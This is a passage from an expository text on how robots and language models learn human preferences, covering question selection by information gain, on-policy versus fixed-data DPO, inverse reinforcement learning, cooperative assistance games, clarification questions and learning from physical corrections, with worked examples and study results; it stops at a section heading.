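These results come from few people. The statistical tests compare individual choices, up to 500 per group in the smaller experiments, but 500 choices made by ten people are not 500 independent observations. The researchers also excluded 19 of 49 participants from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the first rewording experiment, mainly for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. The results therefore apply to people who understood a small game well.

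The interventions aim to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, people taught the regret rule averaged 6.3 out of 7, while those taught partial return averaged 4.2. The partial-return group was often giving answers it did not fully endorse, which is harmless if the algorithm knows which rule people are following. The difference between the rules also matters less for language models, where people usually judge one finished answer instead of part of a longer series of actions.

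### Which question is worth asking

A learner can also get more from each comparison by choosing which two options to show. Information theory measures the uncertainty about an answer in bits. If the learner expects one option with probability p, the answer carries

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂ (1 − p)

bits on average. An answer predicted at 50/50 carries 1 bit, and one predicted at 90/10 carries about 0.47.

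These figures are upper limits on how much the learner finds out about preferences, since part of the uncertainty may come from the person choosing at random. Information gain removes that part by taking the current uncertainty about the answer and subtracting the average uncertainty that would remain if the learner already knew the reward function. The robot facing a rug, with a belief of 0.5 that its owner cares about the rug, illustrates the difference.

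| Question to the owner | Chance of the first option if the rug matters | Chance if it does not | Bits in the answer | Bits about the rug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across or stop? | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| Around or across? | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Around or stop? | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Around to the left or to the right? | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |

The last question has the least predictable answer, but it is useless because the owner would choose at random whether or not they care about the rug. The best question leaves out going around, the option an owner who cares about the rug wants most. So a question that is good for learning can seem odd to someone who just wants the job done.

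*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) applies this measure to a robot arm. The robot trains several reward models on the same feedback, then looks for two motions where each model confidently predicts which one the person will prefer but the predictions differ. In one experiment, 500 simulated people each wanted a different balance between the arm's distance from a bowl, its distance from a ball and its height above a table. Each gave one demonstration and then answered ten comparisons. The robot either picked the comparisons by information gain or drew them at random from the same pool.

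By the end, the robot that picked its questions had significantly lower regret, meaning it lost less reward compared with the ideal motion. This is unusually clean evidence for the value of influence, because the two robots differed only in which questions they asked. Both received the same number and kind of answers from people with the same intent. But the simulated people never got tired, and their mistakes exactly followed the formula the robot used to model them.

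The same experiment shows how choosing questions can go wrong. Mehta and Losey also tested DemPref, an earlier method that chooses its own questions but relies on designers to list everything the person might care about. With the full list, DemPref did better than their method. With one item missing, it got worse as the person answered more questions, because it fitted every answer to the two items left on the list.

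### When the person picks the comparison

Choosing what to compare can draw on both a person's knowledge of which differences matter and disagreement among the learner's reward models. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that shows people all of a simulated robot's recent behaviours, arranged by similarity. They can select two groups and mark one as better, which produces several comparisons at once. The interface uses grey lines to suggest groups on which the reward models disagree.

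Kompatscher and colleagues first tested the interface with simulated people on six tasks, five times each. They report that it raised the final policy's return, the total reward it collects, by 69.34% over ordinary pairwise comparison. The pairwise learner was already choosing its questions by disagreement, so the gain came on top of that method. In the best-performing condition, the simulated person chose the groups and used the true rewards to spread the comparisons evenly from the worst behaviour to the best, so the figure measures the benefit of a well-informed teacher who can compare groups.

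The researchers also rescaled the returns so that the middle half of all results ran from 0 to 1, and the 69.34% appears to be a difference of 0.69 on that scale, not a proportional increase. The other two reported gaps between the three methods, 41.3 and 28.04, add up to exactly 69.34, which proportional increases would not do. In the original units, the gains ranged from about 1% in a simple grid world to more than sixfold for a two-legged walker, which the pairwise method barely taught to walk.

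Part of the interface's advantage came from producing more comparisons, an average of 690 against 400 for the pairwise method. When Kompatscher and colleagues held the number equal, its lead over pairwise comparison was no longer statistically significant. In that test, groups that the learner chose did worse than single pairs, and significantly worse than groups the simulated person chose. A likely reason is that the comparisons within a pair of groups resemble one another, so each adds less information than a new pair would.

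Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning then used both interfaces for 21 minutes each. They produced 86.7% more comparisons with the group interface, and their error rate was slightly lower (10.8% against 12.8%). The resulting policies earned 60.9% more reward on average, but the difference was not significant with only ten people. Participants found the group interface more useful but harder to use, and one who got excellent results with it called it more mentally demanding.

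### Fresh answers against fixed collections

A related question for language models is whether the answers people compare should come from the model being trained. Much of the research uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on comparisons. It raises the probability of each winning answer relative to the losing one, measured against the starting model. Engineers can run DPO on a fixed set of comparisons or on new answers the model produces as it changes, known as on-policy data.

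Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared training on fresh answers with training on a fixed collection in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, using a close relative of DPO. On four data sets, training on fresh answers gave better results for the same amount of drift from the starting model. Neither the variety nor the quality of the fixed answers explained the gap, and larger models did not close it. A fixed collection worked better when its answers resembled those of the starting model.

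In this experiment, a preference model rather than a person judged the fresh answers. It had learned from the same human comparisons that the other method used directly, so the advantage came from applying old human judgements to the current behaviour of the model being trained, without any new information about what people want.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, found that the gap depends on the model. They trained three models on each kind of data and measured how often the models' answers beat a set of reference answers, after adjusting for length.

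| Model | Win rate before | After fixed comparisons | After fresh comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 (8 billion parameters) | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr (7 billion) | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Zephyr, after a first round on fixed comparisons | 20.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Fresh answers were about three times as effective as fixed ones for Llama-3, but less than half as effective for Zephyr at first. Sun and colleagues propose that training has two stages. In the first, the model's own answers are all rather poor, so it benefits more from the more varied answers written by other models. In the second, once it has learned from those, comparisons between its own answers become more useful. The Zephyr results fit this account well, since fresh answers became more effective than fixed ones after one round.

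*InCo-DPO* (2025) reports the same pattern with different models. For a version of Mistral with little previous training of this kind, answers from a much stronger model worked better than Mistral's own, while models that had already learned to follow instructions did better with fresh answers. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) finds that the kind of task matters too. Fresh answers help mostly where there is a right answer, as in mathematics, and make little difference for open-ended work such as creative writing, where preferences count most.

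*P²-DPO* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a winning answer provides almost no training signal if the starting model would almost never write it, because DPO's formula divides by that tiny probability and treats the answer as already learned. But this can happen only once the model in training differs from the starting model. When training begins, the two models are identical, so the ratio of their probabilities is 1 and even a very unlikely answer has a normal effect. Zephyr and Mistral also improved by learning from other models' answers, which is further evidence against a general rule.

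The advantage of fresh data has held up for models that already follow instructions, but it has shrunk or reversed for weaker ones. The evidence about people's preferences is weaker than it appears, because AI judges supplied the labels in much of this work, including all of Sun and colleagues' comparisons.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labelling the most informative pairs of fresh answers works better than labelling pairs picked at random. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, with AI judges as labellers, selecting pairs gave no consistent improvement and made each round of selection and training take about 20 times as long. It did help to prevent collapses in one small model, Gemma-2B, which lost almost ten points of general ability on average when trained on random pairs labelled by one of the judges.

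This result seems to contradict Mehta and Losey's, possibly because the learners started from very different positions and used different selection rules. The robot started with an untrained network and had ten questions, while the language models had already learned a great deal and received thousands of labels. Oh and colleagues chose prompts on which the model's answers were unpredictable, then took the pairs with the largest gap in the model's own implied scores. Under Bradley–Terry, a large gap means that the model can already predict the winner, so this rule may have passed over the most informative pairs. The result is strong evidence against one resource-intensive method, but weaker evidence against information gain.

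### What a question costs

Information gain is usually calculated as if every question were equally easy to answer, but people find some harder than others. Suppose the owner has trouble imagining the choice between "across" and "stop", so their β for that question falls from 1 to 0.5. The expected information about the rug then drops from 0.41 bits to 0.15, half of what the easier choice between "around" and "across" would provide. A learner that ignores difficulty would still ask the harder question.

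Asking also takes time. Mehta and Losey's robot has to act out two motions before the person can choose, and a chat assistant that asks for clarification keeps its user waiting. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that training a language model on fresh data requires a judge to be available throughout. It describes a compromise in which engineers generate one batch of answers before training starts or resumes, then mix it with a fixed collection. This suits the labour market Lambert describes, where developers may have to book labellers weeks in advance and cannot easily send them a new question whenever the model changes.

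A better interface can make hard questions easier, but it can also make people slower to answer. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) split long answers into short claims, faded the less relevant ones and linked those that matched. In a study with 160 people, this raised accuracy by 4.7% and added 18 seconds to each judgement. Accuracy meant agreement with the choice recorded in an existing data set, so the gain may partly reflect closer conformity with earlier labellers. Accuracy rose more, by 6.4%, when people were unsure of their answer, which suggests using the slower interface only for comparisons that people find difficult.

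## Demonstrations that are only observed and demonstrations meant to teach

Demonstrations are easy to collect because they can come from people who are just doing a task, whereas a comparison requires someone to stop and judge. But how a robot should interpret a demonstration depends on whether the person meant to teach, as with the two recordings of the dishwasher.

### Copying the behaviour or inferring the goal

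A robot can use a demonstration in two ways. It can copy the person by learning what they do in each situation and doing the same. Or it can infer the reward function behind the behaviour and then work out how to score well on it. Researchers call this inference inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and ends with behaviour.

Suppose the owner has always walked around the rug, but now moves it to the other side of the room. A robot that copied the owner's path will still make the old detour, and may walk straight across the rug. But if the robot inferred that the owner dislikes treading on the rug, it can plan a new path, which may be better than the owner's.

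Copying also tends to go wrong over long tasks, because each small error puts the machine in a situation that the demonstrations didn't cover. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) recorded five people building houses in a version of Minecraft and trained a network to copy their moves. People completed 80% of a house in ten minutes, while the network completed 41%. The network's figure rose to 75% when a planner that had been told the intended house helped choose the moves. A robot that watches a stranger isn't told the goal and has to infer it.

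### Many goals fit the same behaviour

An owner who walks around the rug may want to protect it, find it slippery, or like the view from the window on the way, and the walk alone doesn't show which. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that infinitely many reward functions fit a person's behaviour in a single task. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because adding the same constant to every reward changes neither the best behaviour nor the prediction for a comparison. But the ambiguity between the slippery rug and the view from the window matters, because the two explanations imply different paths once the furniture moves.

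Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a deeper ambiguity. People make systematic mistakes, so their behaviour depends on what they want and also on how they go about getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann call the second part the planner. It is the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, with all of the person's biases included. A robot sees only the behaviour and has to divide it between the two. For the walk around the rug, the possible divisions include these:

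| What the owner wants | How the owner chooses |
|---|---|
| To keep off the rug | Takes the best path |
| To tread on the rug | Takes the worst path |
| Nothing at all | Walks around rugs regardless of what they want |
| To do exactly what they in fact do | Takes the best action at each moment |

All four fit the walk perfectly, and each can be extended to fit anything else the owner does, so watching the owner in more rooms doesn't help. The proof is that for any behaviour, there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward function is. A robot that assumes nothing about the planner can't rule out a reward function under which its own policy loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy would.

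Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do with this kind of problem, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the explanation. The perverse owner in the second row takes hardly more code than the sensible one in the first, since the program only needs to reverse the signs of the reward function and the planner. The third and fourth rows are among the simplest explanations, because they need little beyond a description of the behaviour.

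A realistic account of a person must specify much more, including how strong each bias is and why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann use arguments of this kind to support the conjecture that any realistic account is more complex than the degenerate ones. The result about reversed signs is firmer, although it too assumes a reasonable programming language.

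The choice formula used for the rug has the same symmetry. It depends on β multiplied by the reward, so an owner who hates treading on the rug and has a β of 1 behaves exactly like an owner who loves it and has a β of −1. Assuming a positive β rules out the second owner. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, meaning a belief about what people are likely to want, or what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, that observation cannot supply.

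Few people would object to assuming a positive β, but choosing assumptions is harder when reasonable observers disagree. Someone who stays up until three every night may love the quiet or may be unable to put the phone down, and a log of bedtimes is consistent with either explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann don't see the result as a reason to give up. People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes, so they must share some normative assumptions, and a robot might need only a few of them.

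### Watching the same person in new tasks

If the robot can assume that the person acts well, new tasks can resolve much of the remaining ambiguity. In Amin and colleagues' set-up, the same person faces a series of tasks and in each one pursues the sum of two rewards. The robot knows the first, which is specific to the task, and has to learn the second, which the person brings to every task. For example, a car that earns points for parallel parking can park perfectly while boxing in the neighbours. The reason to avoid this comes from the person's general idea of good driving, which is part of the second reward.

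When the robot can choose the tasks, it can measure the hidden reward by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Suppose standing on the rug is worth −0.6 to the owner, on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with standing elsewhere.

1. With no bonus on offer, the owner steps off the rug, so the value is below 0.
2. The robot sets a task with a bonus of 0.5 for staying on the rug. The owner still steps off, so the value is below −0.5.
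3. With a bonus of 0.75, the owner stays, so the value is above −0.75.

Three demonstrations have narrowed the range from a width of 2 to 0.25, and ten would narrow it to about 0.002. The robot can do this for every location at once, so the number of demonstrations needed doesn't grow with the size of the room.

Few robots can rearrange a person's life in this way. Amin and colleagues therefore also study tasks that arrive in any order, even the least helpful one. The robot proposes a policy for each task, and the person gives a demonstration only if the policy falls short by more than a set tolerance. The robot keeps a region of reward functions that are still possible and acts on the one at its centre. Each mistake cuts away about half of the region, and the robot then draws a new, slightly larger boundary around what remains. For d features of the reward and a tolerance of ε, the number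 of mistakes is at most

2d(d + 1) · ln( 4√d / ε )

With three features and a tolerance of 0.1, that comes to about 100 mistakes, and with ten features to about 1,000. These are worst cases, but Amin and colleagues also prove that the number of mistakes must grow with the number of features when the robot can't choose its tasks.

A limit on mistakes does not guarantee that the robot ever learns the reward function. If the same task comes up every day, the robot can copy the first demonstration forever without making a mistake or learning more about why the person does it that way. It will need that knowledge the first time the task is different. Influence over the data matters here too, because a robot can identify the reward if it picks the tasks but may not if it takes them as they come.

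The method also relies on the person's demonstrations being optimal, so it doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. A perverse owner who always did the opposite of what they wanted would avoid a bonus, but the robot could recognize this as perverse only if it already knew that the owner wanted the bonus, which is itself a normative assumption.

If a robot errs halfway through a task and a person then demonstrates the whole task from the beginning, the person may never encounter the situation that caused the error. Amin and colleagues instead have the person take over from the point of the error.

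### Showing and doing

So far the person has behaved as if nobody were learning from them, but people act differently when they know that somebody is. Mark Ho, Michael Littman and colleagues tested this in 2016 with sixty people recruited online. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes and reanalyses the experiment. Each person moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points, and each point earned them two cents. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or lost the person 2 points per step, so there were eight possible reward functions.

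One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group was told that somebody else would watch the demonstration and then play on a different grid, and that the learner's points would count towards the demonstrator's bonus. People in this teaching group were more likely to visit several safe colours on the way and to loop back and forth over safe tiles. An observer who assumes that people take efficient routes would find the loops aimless, but for somebody who knows the demonstration is a lesson, a loop over the purple tiles clearly shows that purple is safe.

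Safe tiles carried no penalty, so these teachers were free to be thorough. Teaching usually means doing the task less efficiently. A person who demonstrates how to make coffee efficiently will not show where the spare coffee is, or what to do if somebody leaves the pot on the hot plate. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use this example in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to argue that watching an expert at work is a poor way to learn. They also point out that a robot that simply adopted the person's reward function would want coffee for itself.

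"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes an alternative, a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a belief about which reward functions are likely. In each round, both players see the state of the world, act, and see what the other did. Neither is rewarded for teaching or learning itself, but the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, because both get more reward when the robot is better informed. Later work also calls this an "assistance game".

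An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows why an expert demonstration can be the wrong one to give. A person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She can make two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, she values staples slightly more.

| | She makes two staples | She makes one of each |
|---|---|---|
| Value of what she makes | 1.02 | 1.00 |
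| What the robot concludes | She prefers staples, perhaps strongly | She values them about equally |
| What the robot makes | 90 staples | 50 of each |
| Value of what the robot makes | 45.9 | 50 |

An expert who counts only the reward from her own work would make two staples. Making one of each lowers that reward by 0.02 but gains her 4.1 from the robot. Comparing the loss and gain across all values of θ shows that she should make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. If she ignored the robot, she would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

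Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot across a map with several attractive areas, using 500 randomly drawn reward functions. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A demonstrator who took account of what the robot would infer also visited other good areas, and the robot then earned significantly more reward. The robot still interpreted this demonstration as an ordinary expert's, so the improvement came from the demonstrator's choice of route.

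### A robot that expects to be taught

A robot could also take into account that the person is trying to teach it. In the best pair of strategies for the cooperative game, the robot does this, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that pair as if the two players could agree on everything beforehand, and real people haven't agreed on a strategy with the robot. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) replaces the perfectly coordinated person with one who chooses noisily, according to the choice formula. Its solution has four parts.

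1. For every goal the person might have, the robot calculates how well the team can expect to do after each of the person's possible actions. This includes the effect of the action on what the robot will believe.
2. The person is more likely to take actions with a higher value for the team, with β setting how reliably they do so.
3. After seeing an action, the robot uses these probabilities to update its belief by Bayes' rule.
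4. The robot takes the action with the highest expected value, given its belief.

The value of an action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the interpretation depends on the value. The robot therefore works backwards from the end of the task to find values and interpretations that are consistent with each other.

In Fisac and colleagues' example, a person and a robot cook together. The person wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad, which needs spinach. She waits instead of adding spinach. An ordinary robot assumes she acts as though it already knew the recipe, and it learns too little from the pause to change its mind. A robot that expects her to teach it infers that she must want soup, because she would have added the spinach if she wanted salad. Although her actions are the same in both cases, only the second robot helps finish the soup.

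Fisac and colleagues then calculated how often the team would cook the right dish out of four.

| How reliably the person chooses | Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning | Teaching person and robot that expects it |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always the best action | 71% | 100% |

The gains are large once the person is fairly reliable. But these calculations represent the person with a formula, and the robot uses exactly that formula as its model of her. The person also takes into account what the robot might infer in the second column but not in the first.

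Two sensible players can misunderstand each other if they follow different conventions. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who presses a red or a blue button to ask a robot for a red or a blue object. Pressing blue to request the red object would work just as well if the robot interpreted it that way. People usually settle on the obvious convention, although it has no mathematical advantage over the reverse.

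Solving the game also takes a lot of computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made it exponentially easier by using the fact that the person already knows everything relevant. Their method also allows for people who don't act perfectly. In the larger problems it could solve, the best behaviour it calculated for the person again included teaching.

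### When the robot is wrong about being taught

Milli and Dragan ask what happens if a robot misjudges whether it is being taught. In their example, a robot has to work out whether it may walk on the grass, and it sees a person take the pavement. A person who is allowed on the grass and is just going somewhere takes each route half the time. A teacher who is allowed on the grass would always walk on it, to show that this is allowed. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, a literal robot, which assumes the person is just going somewhere, now assigns probability 2/3 to the grass being forbidden, while a robot that assumes the person is teaching assigns probability 1.

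If the person is a teacher, the literal robot has the right answer but too little confidence in it. If the person was just going somewhere, the robot that expects a teacher will be certain and wrong one time in three. Milli and Dragan prove that the second mismatch never gives a better result than the first in any game where both players have the same reward. The four combinations always rank as follows, from best to worst, though some may tie.

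| Robot | Person | Why the result is at least as good as the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Expects a teacher | Teaches | This robot is the best match for a teaching person |
| Literal | Teaches | The person adapts their behaviour to help a literal robot |
| Literal | Just does the task | This robot is the best match for such a person |
| Expects a teacher | Just does the task | – |

Milli and Dragan then gave both robots the demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' experiment and measured how often each one picked the right reward function out of eight. As predicted, the robot that expected a teacher did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the other robot with people who were teaching, contrary to the theory. This difference was not statistically significant, so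 the safest reading is that expecting a teacher didn't help even when the person was teaching.

Part of the explanation is that people who set out to teach don't do so consistently. Of the people just doing the task, 89.7% were better fitted by the model of somebody doing the task, but only 70.0% of those asked to teach were better fitted by the model of a teacher. In simulations where 70% of people taught and the rest just did the task, the robot that expected a teacher fell to 90% accuracy, while the literal robot was hardly affected. The same happened when each simulated person switched between teaching and doing from move to move. Accuracy was 97% if everybody taught half the time, but again 90% with the mixture that best fitted each individual.

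This accounts for a drop of about ten percentage points, which would still leave the robot that expects a teacher ahead of the literal robot. Milli and Dragan conclude that real teachers must depart from the model in other, unidentified ways, and that the literal robot is more robust to those too.

Giving the robot a more accurate model of teachers did not improve its guesses. The researchers also prove that a model can predict behaviour better and still lead to worse guesses about what people want. Their proof uses a case in which one goal is twice as common as the other, but the robot thinks both are equally common. An error in the model of behaviour then happens to cancel out the error in the robot's starting belief. The proof does not show how often this happens.

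The objection is strong for a robot that meets strangers, but it comes from one simple game. The people in that game believed they were teaching another person, and they may teach a robot differently, especially after practice. Milli and Dragan suggest building simple robots that people find easy to teach. The literal robot's advantage would then grow as its users gained experience, because the second row of the table is better than the third.

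### The cooperative game with real people

Until recently, work on the cooperative game used problems with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game has more than 10^400. A person sees a transparent blueprint of a house, and an assistant has to help build it without seeing the blueprint. The pair gains a point each time either player correctly places or removes a block, and loses a point each time either does so incorrectly.

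A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this because most of the assistant's blocks were wrong early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. *AssistanceZero*, which extends the chess and Go program AlphaZero, separates guessing the goal from acting on it. A network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and the assistant uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves. With the same simulated person, the best version of the standard method built 7% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 27% and saved the person 42 actions out of 200.

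The assistant also needs a model of the person, and Laidlaw and colleagues largely avoid choosing between a literal model and a teaching one. They trained the model on 18 recorded building sessions and added planning towards the goal. An experienced player had helped in half of the sessions, so if people act differently around a helper, the model can learn this from the recordings without a theory of teaching. Models that assumed people pursue the goal almost perfectly predicted real players poorly and built much faster than they did.

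Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant with real players. Each player built the same house four times: alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human. Players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others with the same fault.

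The imitator represents how companies train chat assistants before they use human comparisons. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test full RLHF because it is hard to judge whether one small action, such as a step left or right, is better than another. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that inferring the goal works better than copying a helper, but no direct evidence about how the cooperative game compares with learning from human comparisons.

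*Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a person's ordinary work with deliberate feedback. A robot arm passed ingredients to a person, who assembled a pizza. The person could press one button to approve of what the robot had just done and another to disapprove. The method, PIE, also treats each of the person's actions as a choice among the actions open to them at that moment. Somebody who puts cheese on before sauce probably also wants the robot to pass the cheese first. These actions are implicit feedback, because the person is trying to make a pizza rather than teach the robot.

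The method assumes that the same preferences govern what people do and what they want from the robot. That is plausible for the order of ingredients but less plausible for tidiness, since a person who works untidily may still want a tidy robot. The robot also started with a list of the eight features that could matter, six for the order of ingredients and two for how crowded the work surface was.

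| Evidence used | Error in simulation | Error with 21 people | Robot actions in conflict with the person's preferences (21 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 0.25 | 1.01 | 47% |
| The person's own actions only | 0.24 | 0.91 | 33% |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.85 | 36% |

The error is the distance between the estimated preferences and the true ones. In simulation, using both kinds of evidence was clearly best. With real people, the differences were in the same direction but could have been due to chance (p = 0.07), and using only the person's own actions led to the fewest conflicts. Real participants made three pizzas instead of ten and, unlike the simulated ones, didn't press the buttons after every action.

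All three rows draw on the same sessions, so the kinds of evidence can be compared fairly directly. Candon and colleagues estimated people's preferences only after the sessions, so the robot aimed only to finish the pizza and didn't take those preferences into account. The study therefore can't show whether people would act or press buttons differently with a robot that was visibly adapting to them.

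### The game applied to language models

Laidlaw and colleagues propose treating a conversation as a cooperative game in which the user's and assistant's messages are the moves, the hidden reward depends on the task the user has in mind, and the assistant has a reason to ask when it isn't sure. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) implement a version of this in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their method, REVOIR, uses a language model to list several things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and asks a question only if the expected improvement in the final result outweighs the trouble of asking.

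The rug example shows how this differs from asking the most informative question. If the robot believes with probability 0.5 that the rug matters, its best move is to go around, which is worth 2. With a reliable answer, it could cross when the rug doesn't matter, which is worth 3, and go around otherwise, so the expected value rises to 2.5. The question is worth asking if it burdens the owner by less than 0.5. If going around were as good as crossing for an owner who didn't mind the rug, the answer would be just as informative but have no value, because the robot would go around anyway.

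The value of a question also depends on what happens after a mistake. Most earlier methods assumed that the conversation ends when the assistant acts. If the user can easily correct a wrong answer, acting also provides information, and in REVOIR, asking first then often has no benefit.

On a test in which an assistant plans household tasks to suit a user's preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of those preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44%, and REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions. REVOIR also scored about six points higher than an assistant that always asked. Language models that reasoned at length without this method asked for clarification less often as their reasoning effort increased.

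*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) builds the trade-off into training instead. An assistant practises with a simulated user and receives the penalty for each option as part of its input, so a developer can make the same model ask more or less often. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) addresses the problem of conventions with efficient procedures that let a person and an assistant reach nearly optimal strategies through repeated interaction. The guarantee applies when the person also follows the procedure, which real users have no reason to do.

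The users in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests were also language models. To make the tests harder, the researchers gave the assistant an internal model of the user that differed from the simulated user. This avoids the perfect match in Fisac and colleagues' calculations, but two language models may still resemble each other more than either resembles a person. Milli and Dragan's robot did well in simulation but not with demonstrations from real people.

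## Corrections of what the system is doing

A correction starts from the system's own behaviour. In a demonstration, as Mehta and Losey define it, a person guides the robot arm through the whole task. A correction pairs the motion the robot was carrying out with the shorter motion the person replaced it with, so unlike a demonstration, it includes a motion the person rejected.

A correction also gives more information than a veto, because it indicates what the system should do instead. Somebody who pushes a robot's arm lower shows roughly where it should go, whereas switching the robot off only rejects its plan. Similarly, a user who rewrites a sentence supplies the fix, which a complaint in a chat may not.

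### From a push to a new reward function

Robots that work near people usually treat a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the most common method, the arm behaves as if a spring connected it to its planned path. It gives way when somebody pushes and returns when they let go. If it was carrying a mug too high above the table, it goes back to that height, and the person has to keep pushing until the task ends.

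*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) treats a person's push on the robot as evidence about the reward function. It assumes that the reward of a path is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties such as height above the table. The robot knows the features but not the weights, which it learns during the task in five steps.

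1. The robot plans the best path under its current weights and starts to follow it.
2. When the person pushes, the robot bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push and takes the result as the path the person intended.
3. It adds up each feature along the planned path and along the intended one.
4. It shifts each weight in proportion to the difference.
5. It plans a new path with the new weights and carries on, repeating the process for as long as the person pushes.

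The update rule in the fourth step is

θ_new = θ_old + α · ( Φ(intended path) − Φ(planned path) )

Here θ is the list of weights, Φ is the list of feature totals and α sets how far one push can move the weights. The rule comes from the choice formula, with a penalty for the effort of pushing the arm subtracted from the path's reward. Bajcsy and colleagues add a starting belief that the weights are close to the robot's initial guess, then approximate the most probable weights. The effort penalty drops out because it doesn't depend on the weights.

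Suppose a robot is carrying a cup and knows two features, its height and its tilt, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It already avoids tilting but is indifferent to height. The owner pushes the arm down and tips the cup slightly in the process. With α at 1, the update is:

| | Height | Tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Intended path | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Difference | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Weight before the push | 0 | −0.5 |
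| Weight after the push | −0.3 | −0.4 |

Under the new weights, the planned path scores −0.28 and the path the owner pushed the arm onto scores −0.23. A low and level path, with a height of 0.5 and a tilt of 0.1, scores −0.19, so the robot will choose that path if it can, rather than the one it was pushed onto. The new weights also apply to the rest of the task, so if the robot later passes over a second table, it will stay low there too.

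However, the tilt weight has moved in the wrong direction, because the rule treats every change as deliberate. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) address this by assuming that a person tries to change only one feature at a time. The robot infers which feature the person most likely meant to change, roughly the one that changed most, and updates only that weight. In the example, the height weight moves to −0.3 and the tilt weight stays at −0.5. People can still correct several features during a task, but if a single push is meant to change two, the robot learns about only one of them.

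These rules are shortcuts, needed because the most general version of the problem, which Losey and colleagues describe as a cooperative game between a person and a robot, is far too slow to solve while somebody is holding the robot's arm. The robot therefore keeps one best guess about the weights instead of a range of possibilities, and never acts just to learn more about them. In Losey and colleagues' simulations, this approach performed only slightly worse than a more complete solution calculated offline.

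Bajcsy and colleagues tested the original rule with ten people, all with technical backgrounds. Each corrected a robot arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. They did every task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that used impedance control and never updated its weights. With the learning robot, people applied less total force, for less time, and the arm came closer to the desired motion (all p < 0.0001). On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning robot's understanding of the task at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for the other robot. They did not find the learning robot significantly more predictable, and one participant thought that a hard enough push switched it into another mode.

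The researchers showed people the desired motion beforehand, since they had no other way to measure success. The study therefore tests whether people can communicate a known goal by pushing the robot, but not how well the method recovers their own preferences. The robot was also given in advance the only two features that mattered: speed and the feature each task was about.

### Pushes about something the robot has no feature for

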